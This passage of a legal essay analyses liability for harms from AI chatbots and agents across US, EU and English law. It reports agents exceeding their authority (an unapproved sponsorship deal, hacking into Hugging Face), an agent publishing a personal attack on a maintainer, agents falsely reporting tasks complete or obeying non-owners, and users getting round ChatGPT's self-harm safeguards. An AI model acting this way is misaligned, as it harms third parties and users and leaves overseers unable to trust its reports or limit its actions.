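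OpenAI's argument that Adam bypassed its protections is better. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions. The more effort the bypass took, the stronger this argument is. No developer can block everyone who tries hundreds of altered requests, but a developer should expect a teenager to give a false reason for a question. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT itself had suggested the reason Adam gave. If so, OpenAI's product contributed to the misuse.

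The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He also said that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market and had twice changed its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If the evidence supports him, OpenAI can hardly call those discussions improper use. The parental consent argument has a similar weakness, because OpenAI introduced parental controls only after the lawsuit began.

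### When a deliberate act breaks the chain

A court may reduce the damages for a suicide even if the defendant had a duty to prevent it. In the English case *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), officers knew that a prisoner might take his own life but left him an opportunity, and he killed himself. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected the police's argument that the prisoner's choice had broken the chain of causation, but it halved the damages because the prisoner shared responsibility for his death.

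A chatbot company would reply that it has no prisoner in custody. The families in San Francisco can also use an older California decision, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Under its reasoning, suicide breaks the chain of causation if the victim understood the act and could have resisted the impulse, but not if the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that made the impulse uncontrollable.

According to OpenAI's filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. This evidence could persuade a jury that he would have died anyway. His vulnerability alone would not be a defence, because a defendant who makes an existing illness worse is generally liable for the additional harm.

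A user's crime against a stranger raises a further difficulty because the victim has no relationship with the developer. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack.

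Americans ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. Millions of people now confide in chatbots, but developers don't examine or treat them, so imposing the same duty on developers for every alarming message would be a large step. The case for liability is stronger if the system encouraged the violence, because the claim then concerns what the product did and not only the developer's failure to warn.

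### Dividing a $100,000 loss

If the user's act does not break the chain of causation, an American court usually divides the blame. California and New York reduce a victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault, however large it is. Most states also reduce the damages but award nothing if the victim's share exceeds a limit, usually half. Florida adopted that limit for most negligence claims in 2023. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, a victim who was even slightly careless generally recovers nothing for negligence.

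Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a user follows it carelessly, and someone else suffers a $100,000 loss. A jury finds the developer 70% at fault and the user 30%. Medical bills and lost earnings make up $60,000 of the loss, and pain and suffering make up the other $40,000. The user has no money. The table shows what the victim can collect from the developer in a negligence claim.

| State rule | If the user is the victim | If a stranger is the victim |
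|---|---|---|
| Fault reduces damages; full joint and several liability | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| California | $70,000 | $88,000 |
| Florida | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia | Nothing | $100,000 |

California applies joint and several liability only to economic losses, so the developer pays all $60,000 of those and 70% of the $40,000 in non-economic losses. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, which leaves the stranger, who was not at fault, $30,000 short.

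If the jury instead put 60% of the blame on an injured user, the user would recover $40,000 in California and nothing in Florida. Evidence that the user ignored warnings or worked around a filter could therefore bar recovery in Florida but only reduce it in California.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, and both their estates have sued OpenAI. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate is among the claimants in the federal suit, and that a bank acting for his mother's estate sued about three weeks earlier in a California state court. OpenAI can use his conduct to reduce or defeat his estate's claim. His mother was not the user, so his conduct should not reduce her estate's damages, except to the extent that California limits joint and several liability.

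Florida has an exception that could matter in the university case. Its Supreme Court held in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) that a business that had negligently failed to prevent a shooting could not reduce its share by blaming the gunman. In 2023 the legislature changed this rule for claims against property owners and operators, but a chatbot company would not obviously benefit. If the lawsuit survives and the exception applies, OpenAI might have to pay the entire loss.

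The European Union's directive protects strangers more consistently. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce a developer's liability for a defective product. A stranger in the example could collect all €100,000 from the developer, even if the user had acted deliberately. The developer could still argue that the product wasn't defective, or that the defect didn't cause the harm. A court may also reduce or refuse damages if the injured person, or anyone they are responsible for, was at fault. That could include a young child.

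Article 12 makes companies responsible for the same harm jointly and severally liable, and Article 14 lets whichever of them paid seek repayment from the others under national law. However, a large app maker can agree by contract not to seek repayment from a small software company that supplied a defective component. The victim may still sue the small company.

### When the user changes the model

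American courts have long dealt with removed safeguards, mostly on machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand when he reached through a hole his employer had cut in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the machine was safe when sold and the employer had substantially altered it. By analogy, a developer would have a good defence if someone downloaded its model and retrained it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

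Two later New York decisions limit that defence. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a claim over a forklift with a detachable overhead guard proceed, because the manufacturer might have deliberately designed it for use without the guard. A developer that supplies a filter with an off switch is in a similar position. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court held that the maker of a meat grinder could be liable for failing to warn of the danger of using it without its guard. A developer that publishes weights should therefore explain what its safeguards do and the risks of removing them.

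Whether a modifier counts as a manufacturer under the EU directive depends on how substantial the modification was and who controlled it. If safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

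The first condition could leave a developer worse off for assessing risks thoroughly. If its risk assessment predicts that people will retrain its model to remove refusals, a company that does so may argue that its change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. A court could avoid this result by treating the prediction as a warning about the change rather than approval of it.

Control also matters. A modification remains within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carried it out, authorised it or consented to it. A developer that sells fine-tuning (further training on a customer's examples) probably authorises the resulting changes. If so, it can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the original release.

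When someone alters downloaded weights, the developer's liability may depend on the licence. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But many open-model licences expressly allow people to publish altered versions, and a claimant could call that authorisation. The developer's best evidence would be a test in which the original model refuses the dangerous request and the altered one complies. The claimant might reply that the original release was defective because its protection was so easy to remove.

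The directive doesn't treat a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards at home as a manufacturer, because that status requires commercial supply or use. If the altered model injures a neighbour, the hobbyist may be liable under ordinary national law. If it injures the hobbyist, a court may reduce the damages because of the hobbyist's own fault.

Many deployers change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Suppose an app maker's system prompt tells a model to stay in character as a romantic partner, even in an emergency. Under Article 11, the developer of a defective component escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the product maker's instructions. The developer could use this defence if its model handled emergencies well without the prompt, but the defence should fail if the model also handled them badly on its own.

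The AI Act uses a different threshold for its regulatory duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. A startup that removes them could therefore avoid those duties and still be liable as a manufacturer for injuries its version causes.

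### What the terms of service can shift

The leading developers use contracts to limit their liability and to assign responsibility for outputs to the user. OpenAI's 2025 terms made users responsible for ensuring that their prompts and the resulting outputs did not break the law. OpenAI also told users to check outputs for accuracy. Anthropic and Google similarly warned users not to rely on their systems without checking.

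Business customers often get an *indemnity*, a promise that the developer will cover the cost of certain claims against them. The table shows the main American terms as of 2025.

| Company | Most it would owe a consumer | When it would not cover a business customer's copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever was higher | The customer should have known the output infringed, had altered it, or had ignored or disabled filters or citations |
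| Anthropic | $100 or six months' fees, whichever was higher | The claim arose from the customer's inputs or changes, or from a use the customer should have known was infringing |
| Google | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever was higher | The customer should have known the output infringed, had altered it, had bypassed filters, or kept using it after a complaint |

For someone who paid $20 a month for a year, these caps come to $240 at OpenAI and Google and $120 at Anthropic. If they applied to the injured user in the earlier example, they would cut a $70,000 award to $240 or less.

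Contract terms that limit liability often don't apply to physical injuries. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use its sales contract to avoid strict liability for a defect. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding or limiting its liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. Article 15 of the EU directive invalidates any contract term that limits or excludes a company's liability to the injured person under the directive.

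Developers may also be unable to rely on their contract terms when the user is a child. Under California law, a minor can cancel most contracts, and if the minor dies, the heirs can do so. Adam Raine's parents may therefore be able to cancel his agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that Adam knew the rules and was at fault for ignoring them, because that argument doesn't require a valid contract.

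The caps matter more for financial losses between businesses, because courts are much more willing to enforce what two businesses agreed when no one is hurt. An example is a chatbot that miscalculates a company's prices and costs it $100,000. English law can still require a cap to be reasonable if it is part of a company's standard terms.

The conditions on the indemnities resemble the distinction the Munich court drew between simple and provoked prompts. If a shop asks for an original slogan and unknowingly prints a protected one, the developer's indemnity could cover it. A shop that asks for the lyrics of "Männer" and prints them on T-shirts should have known they were protected, so it would probably have to cover the claim itself. The developer has a commercial reason to offer the indemnity, since businesses would hesitate to publish its system's outputs if they had to bear every copyright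 claim alone.

None of this reduces what the songwriter can claim, because the songwriter never agreed to the contract that divides the cost between OpenAI and the shop. If OpenAI pays the songwriter and its terms make the shop responsible, OpenAI can try to recover the money from the shop, but it bears the loss if the shop is bankrupt. A shop with a valid indemnity from OpenAI still has to answer the songwriter's claim, even though OpenAI covers the cost.

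### When a disclaimer works

Even without a contract, a disclaimer can defeat a claim if it changes how a reader understands the output. This happened in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not access the internet. After he tried several more times, it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money.

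Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation anyway. The judge granted *summary judgment*, which ends a case after the parties have gathered evidence if nothing remains for a jury to decide. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three independent grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, given OpenAI's disclaimers and ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link.
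2. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to show that it knew the statement was probably false.
3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage, and he had never asked for a correction.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would invent facts. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard. It will therefore usually meet that standard, while smaller developers may not.

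Walters had warned the court about giving disclaimers too much weight. In the brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who passes on a story after saying it may not be true. Goldman similarly observes that if disclaimers prevent liability, lawsuits over invented facts will fail.

The comparison with a gossip is a good one, but the ruling depended on more than the notices. Riehl knew the foundation, had used ChatGPT before and checked the claim. An employer who asks about a job applicant may lack that knowledge and experience, not check the answer, and forward it to colleagues who have never seen OpenAI's terms. Tedone's *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (2026) argues that disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI systems more. This seems right,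 and developers add to that trust by advertising how reliable their systems have become.

Mondaq's article, by lawyers who advise AI companies, says that failure-to-warn claims often depend on how visible, well timed and frequent the warnings were, not just on whether the terms of service contained one. A sentence in terms that the user accepted a year earlier probably won't affect how they read an accusation about a named person, but a caution beside the accusation could.

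Walters would probably also have lost in England, but perhaps without any dispute about disclaimers. The Defamation Act 2013 requires a statement to have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. As Tedone explains, such harm is hard to show if the only reader didn't believe the statement. Chatbots make this harder because each user may receive a different answer, so nobody outside the developer can easily tell how many people saw the accusation.

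A disclaimer protects a developer much less when liability doesn't depend on what the reader believed. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge looked at who controlled the unwanted watermarks, and a licence term that makes users responsible for outputs does not give them that control. For a related reason, a Munich court rejected Google's argument that readers can check its sources. A warning above the AI Overview might have led fewer people to believe the publisher was a scam, but Google's system would still have written the accusation.

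## Applying these tests when an AI agent acts

A warning beside an answer helps only if someone reads the answer before it does harm. With an AI agent, nobody may get that chance, because the agent sends the email, makes the payment or deletes the file itself, often while its user is doing something else. A step like this that no person approves is called an *agentic action*.

The user also decides less. Someone who asks a chatbot for lyrics names the song, but someone who tells an agent to find new customers names only a goal, and the system chooses the steps. Perhaps neither the user nor the developer thought of the step that caused the harm. The victim is often a stranger who has not agreed to any terms of service.

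### A sponsorship and an insult

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least meet people there, so he gave the job to an AI agent and went to sleep. The agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

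The other incident harmed someone who had not asked an agent for anything. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he wrote on his blog that he had rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, and that the agent then looked into his past work and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and blog, and did not read the post before it appeared. Shambaugh reported that the operator, who stayed anonymous, had switched the agent between several companies' models.

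### Yao's framework

Yao wants courts to allocate liability by asking how the harmful step relates to what the human had planned. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people who act together have interlocking plans. Each person intends to reach the goal partly through the other's contribution and adjusts to what the other does. An AI system can't share a plan in this sense, but users may treat it as a partner that can and so stop checking its work.

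The framework has three categories: tool use, collaboration and "autonomous drift". Collaboration has two forms, depending on whether the human or the AI gives the directions.

| Category | Example | Legal comparison | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the human controls each step | A text editor | Ordinary product law | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaboration: the human sets a goal, the agent chooses the means | The Davos deal | A client and an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
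| Collaboration: the AI advises, the human acts | A lawyer files court decisions that ChatGPT invented | A professional who relies on a consultant | The professional who did not check, or the developer if the product hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift: the system pursues a goal nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | An employee on a "frolic" | The developer |

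A homeowner who hires a roofer as a contractor usually does not pay when the roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, because the homeowner chose the result and not the method. An employer pays for harm caused by a delivery driver's careless driving, even if the driver was making a short detour for coffee. The employer no longer pays if the driver heads off across the country to see a friend. Lawyers call such a trip a *frolic*, a word an English judge used in 1834.

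A court would classify the particular step that did the harm, not the incident as a whole, by putting four questions to the agent's log:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the system's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation? Examples are acts that are irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders.

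Buying a sponsorship is one way to get into Davos, so Yao treats the deal as an unauthorised means to the goal Heyneman gave the agent, not as a new goal. A request for a speaking slot does not authorise a five-figure payment, so whoever let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or an approval step may be liable. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts.

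Yao splits the Matplotlib incident into stages. When the operator handed over the work, the operator and the agent resembled a client and a contractor. The agent drifted when it turned a rejection into a personal attack, and it then published the attack without review. The drift label is doubtful because shaming a maintainer is one way to get code accepted, and the operator had asked for both code and blog posts. If the log showed that the agent reasoned this way, the attack would be connected to the operator's goal, and the operator could no longer call it a frolic.

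The comparisons support excusing the user more strongly than they support holding the developer liable. When the homeowner is not liable, the passer-by sues the roofer, and when the employer is not liable, the victim sues the driver. Neither sues the school that trained the worker. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so Yao makes the developer liable instead, but that step needs its own basis in negligence or product law. The contractor comparison also favours users who give the vaguest instructions. Courts could limit this problem by borrowing the rule that makes clients liable for choosing a contractor carelessly. Under that rule, someone who gives an untested agent the company credit card might be liable.

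### The Davos bill under the earlier tests

Whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs depends on contract law. If American law applied, he couldn't escape the deal merely because software had made it. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, an electronic agent can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. Heyneman could still argue that he had never authorised this contract. The businessman would reply that Heyneman had let the agent negotiate in his name, which made the agent look authorised. A private instruction such as "spend nothing without asking me" would not necessarily help Heyneman, because the businessman could not see it, but a cap that stops the agent from agreeing would help.

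If Heyneman wanted the developer to bear his loss, the tests from the earlier cases would help him to very different degrees.

*Control over the act.* The Munich judges reasoned that when a prompt leaves the result open, the company behind the system keeps control. Heyneman left the partner, the price and even the type of deal open, so their reasoning favours him. But the German test is for deciding who committed a wrong, and sponsoring a conference isn't a wrong. The test suits Shambaugh's case better, since publishing a false accusation can be one. In either case, a court would need to know who could set the agent's limits and who could lift them.

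The *inducement* test is not met. Heyneman wanted a speaking slot, which is lawful, so the developer did not encourage him to do anything wrong. If the developer had advertised an agent that closes deals while its owner sleeps, Heyneman could still cite the advertisement in his favor, but as a promise about the product.

*Platform immunity.* Section 230 would not protect the developer, because no one else supplied the agent's offer. Shambaugh's case is harder, because the statute protects users of online services as well as providers. The operator could argue that the company whose model wrote the words was another content provider and that the words came from it. That argument should fail if the operator set up the agent to blog, because the operator is then at least partly responsible for what it posted. The website that hosted the blog has a much better claim to immunity.

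*Design defect.* This test carries over best because there is an obvious safer design, in which the agent asks for approval before committing someone's money. Suppose the agent's customers give it 10,000 tasks a month, and 200 of them require such approval. If each approval takes a minute and a user's time is worth $60 an hour, the approvals cost $2,400 a year. Preventing a single $31,000 mistake would save about 13 times that amount. Requiring approval for every email would be harder to justify, since users would soon click "yes" without reading.

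Heyneman's loss is purely financial, which American product liability law generally doesn't compensate, and neither does the EU's new directive. He would have to rely on contract or consumer law, where a liability cap in the developer's terms could leave him with a few hundred dollars. If the agent had deleted his family photographs, the European directive could have covered the loss.

*User fault.* This test also applies to agents, but a court can't judge whether the user was careless from his prompt alone. It would need to know which accounts he had connected, what the product had warned him about and whether he had switched off an approval step. Going to bed while the agent runs is hardly careless if the product is meant to work overnight. Yao would count an informed and specific choice of autonomous mode against the user, but would not treat permission to send replies as permission to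 invent accusations.

| Test | Davos sponsorship | Attack on the maintainer | New facts a court needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the act | Only the reasoning carries over | Carries over | Who could set and lift the agent's limits |
| Inducement | Fails | Fails, unless the operator wanted the attack | Instructions and advertising |
| Platform immunity | No defence for the developer | Protects the blog's host, probably not the operator | Whose words the agent used |
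| Design defect | Fits the fault but not the loss | Fits the fault but probably not the loss | Spending caps, approval steps and their cost |
| User fault | Carries over | Carries over to the operator | Permissions, warnings and changed settings |

Some coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can already require permission before they run certain commands or use the network. Yao points out that these approval steps guard against technical risks, but an agent can send a contract or an accusation in an ordinary email without triggering any of them. Yao's proposed standard for developers would require confirmation at points that matter legally. It would also require the product to show how uncertain its advice is, to check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and to keep a log.

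### What a log can prove

A log can show whether Heyneman saw a request for approval and whether the agent told him the price before agreeing. Yao wants whoever controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If the records are missing, a court could draw conclusions against that party. The EU directive similarly presumes that a product is defective if the company withholds evidence.

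The agent's own account of its work is much weaker evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers probed and attacked a group of agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a memory, tools and messaging accounts. They had email and file storage and could run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. One agent wanted to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program and didn't properly check that the secret was gone. A court should therefore prefer the system's record of commands to the agent's messages about them.

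OpenClaw agents can also edit the files that contain their own instructions, so a file recovered after an incident does not prove what the operator originally wrote. If Shambaugh sued and the file contained an instruction never to back down, he would need the history of changes to show whether the operator or the agent wrote it. If the agent ran on the operator's own computer, that history may exist only there, and the model's developer may have only the requests sent to the model and its answers.

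Shapira and colleagues describe 11 case studies, including one in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often. A log that records only the conversation leaves out much of what shapes an agent, such as the provider's training and the owner's permissions and settings.

Good records can also protect a deployer. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as proof of weak safeguards, and advises companies to document their controls. Records of a tested spending cap, for example, give a company a better defense than simply saying the agent's conduct surprised it.

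### Treating the agent as the deployer's employee

A court could skip most of this inquiry if the law treated an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, as Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose in *AI and Liability*. A company is bound by contracts its human representatives sign and liable for false statements its writers publish, so it should not escape that responsibility by replacing them with software. Otherwise, it would have a reason to replace people just to avoid liability.

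In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow this. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

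The decision supports their result but doesn't rest on a rule about employees. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline liable for its own carelessness in giving wrong information. The distinction can matter because an employer is liable for an employee's negligence even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee perfectly. Under *Moffatt*, a deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

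A true employee rule also requires a wrong by the agent, and under English law an AI system can't commit one. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers filling this gap with a fiction in which a court asks whether a human who did the same things would have acted unlawfully. The article prefers real duties for AI agents, because an AI may work so differently from a person that the comparison is hard to make. The fiction seems good enough for a false statement about fares, but it would work less well for a system that sends 40,000 messages an hour, since no human could do that.

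The rule also protects consumers less than it appears to. Read literally, it would make Heyneman owe the sponsorship, because Heyneman deployed the Davos agent. Schneier and Sanders seem to want a different result for shopping agents, since they ask whether Visa will take responsibility when its AI buys something the customer doesn't want. A court would have to decide whether the deployer is the customer who gives the order or the company that runs the service. The company is the better choice where it sets the spending limits, because it can enforce them for every customer at once.

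*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a compromise in Roman law. A slave could trade with a fund called the *peculium*. The master owed the full debt if he had ordered the transaction, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund. Applied to an AI agent, this rule would limit the user's debt to the agent's budget. If Heyneman had given his agent 500 francs, the businessman could claim up to 500 and would bear the risk of anything above that unless he had asked Heyneman to confirm. The rule works only if outsiders can find out the budget.

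#### The customer and the software company

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California limited an argument often made by companies that sell AI tools, that the customer makes the decisions. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and had got none. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action for other applicants aged 40 and over.

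The "agent" in the Workday case is a company that can be sued and can pay, so the case complements *Moffatt* by reaching the supplier as well as the business that used the tool. It applies narrowly, because the relevant discrimination laws expressly include an employer's agents, and the judge has not found that Workday discriminated. A supplier of general office software would not be in the same position, because Workday's program allegedly took part in the decision, while a spreadsheet only sorts by the column its user picks.

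Deployers object that they can't inspect the model. A hotel that rents a booking agent has no access to its weights or training data, and the developer can change the model overnight. This is a reason to let the hotel recover money from the developer, but a weaker reason to reject the guest's claim against the hotel. Employers can't read their employees' minds either, but they can check references, restrict who signs contracts and monitor results. Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's answers with its own fare rules, and an employer that screens applicants with AI can compare rejection rates by age without reading any code.

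The comparison with employees fails when the same fault appears in many businesses at once. A clerk who misreads a rule causes a problem for one hotel, but if an update makes a model misread cancellation dates, thousands of hotels may owe refunds on the same morning, and none of them could have prevented it by better supervision. Their contracts may also cap what the developer owes them. For faults of this sort, a rule that holds only the deployer responsible leaves the loss with businesses that had little control over it.

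### Whose permission an agent needs

An agent that shops or books for its user has to access other companies' systems. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things there. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and sued in November 2025. Perplexity argued that customers may use an assistant to shop and that the assistant has the same rights as the customer.

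On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She thought Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, which would violate federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. About a week later, the federal appeals court for the western states suspended the order while deciding whether to keep it suspended during Perplexity's appeal.

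The same appeals court had explained the principle with an analogy in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). A woman gives a friend the key to her safe-deposit box, but the bank throws him out because he arrives with a shotgun. Her permission doesn't entitle him to return, because he also needs the bank's. The analogy suits a visitor who endangers the bank, but it fits less well when the owner of the premises competes with the visitor, as Amazon does with its own shopping assistant.

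The customer's instruction to buy toothpaste was no defence for Perplexity, which had built a product that kept entering Amazon's site after Amazon objected. A developer that identified its agent openly and stopped when asked would be in a stronger position.

The AI AGENT Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set up a framework for people to appoint software to act for them online, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission would keep a register of trusted agents, and an agent would have to show websites that it has valid authorisation, according to a summary from the same office (2026). This would give legitimate agents a way to prove whom they act for, but it would not by itself decide who pays when an authorised agent buys the wrong thing.

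Another lawsuit under California's computer-access law involves no customer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking an order against further intrusions rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless but accepts that the breach was serious. OpenAI developed the agents, ran them and gave them their task, so it can't blame a user, but it can point out that nobody there meant them to attack Hugging Face. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require intent, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He urged Congress to make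 AI developers strictly liable.

### What legislators have chosen

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie (2026) sees the law as part of a wider trend towards holding the people and companies behind an agent accountable.

Under AB 316, the operator of the Matplotlib agent could not defeat a claim in a Californian court merely by arguing that the agent acted alone and no human chose the step. The statute creates no new claim and doesn't divide the loss. It leaves disputes about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault open, so the operator could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the post, or that the model's developer deserves most of the blame. Defendants will probably use the fact that the agent acted alone to argue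 that the harm was unforeseeable.

Bills in Congress would go further, and the table compares the main ones with AB 316. None of the federal bills is law, and any not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027 will lapse.

| Measure | Who would pay | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (in force) | Whoever is liable under existing law | Any harm; the statute only removes a defence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer | Its model's unintended actions against third parties |
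| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed September 2026) | The operator, the developer or both, depending on their fault | Damage from hacking |
| AI LEAD Act (introduced 2025) | Mainly the developer; the deployer in some cases | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, and damage to other property |

Transformer describes the SAFE AI Act in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The Act's liability rule fits Shambaugh's case better than Heyneman's, because Shambaugh was a third party and Heyneman was the user. The rule also avoids the problem of intent, since a developer would be liable even for actions it did not want.

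Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would impose criminal and civil liability for hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage, and a developer would be liable if it had failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

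These conditions are stricter on developers than on operators, because "should have known" is a test of carelessness. Roll Call reported that Hawley had earlier spoken of reckless design, which would be harder to prove than carelessness. The lower standard makes sense for a company that can test its model for hacking ability before release. The bill would not cover the Davos deal or the Matplotlib post, because neither agent hacked anything.

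The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would change the Davos case more than any other bill. It treats AI systems as products and covers financial harm, which ordinary product law usually excludes. It defines a product's design to include the choice of training data and any unexpected skills or behaviours the system develops. Heyneman would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and adding an approval step is a good candidate. The developer could not rely on terms that unreasonably limited its liability.

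A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also have to pay what a developer owes if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, with a right to recover the money later. This protects victims, but the bill's definition of a deployer includes people who use a system for personal purposes. Under the bill as written, if the company behind the Matplotlib agent's model had gone bankrupt, a hobbyist could owe Shambaugh everything that company would have owed. Congress could avoid this by limiting the rule to businesses.

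Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Together, the federal proposals put more of the burden on developers than Schneier and Sanders' rule would.

### When several companies' agents meet

The bills are mostly written for cases where the victim can identify the system that caused the harm. That becomes difficult when agents deal with each other. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent, a wholesaler's sales agent and a bank's payment agent come from three developers. The purchasing agent repeats an order when it gets no confirmation, the sales agent delays confirmations when it is busy, and the payment agent approves anything that matches an earlier order. Each behavior is harmless with most partners, but in this case the combination results in the shop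 buying 900 refrigerators instead of the three it needed.

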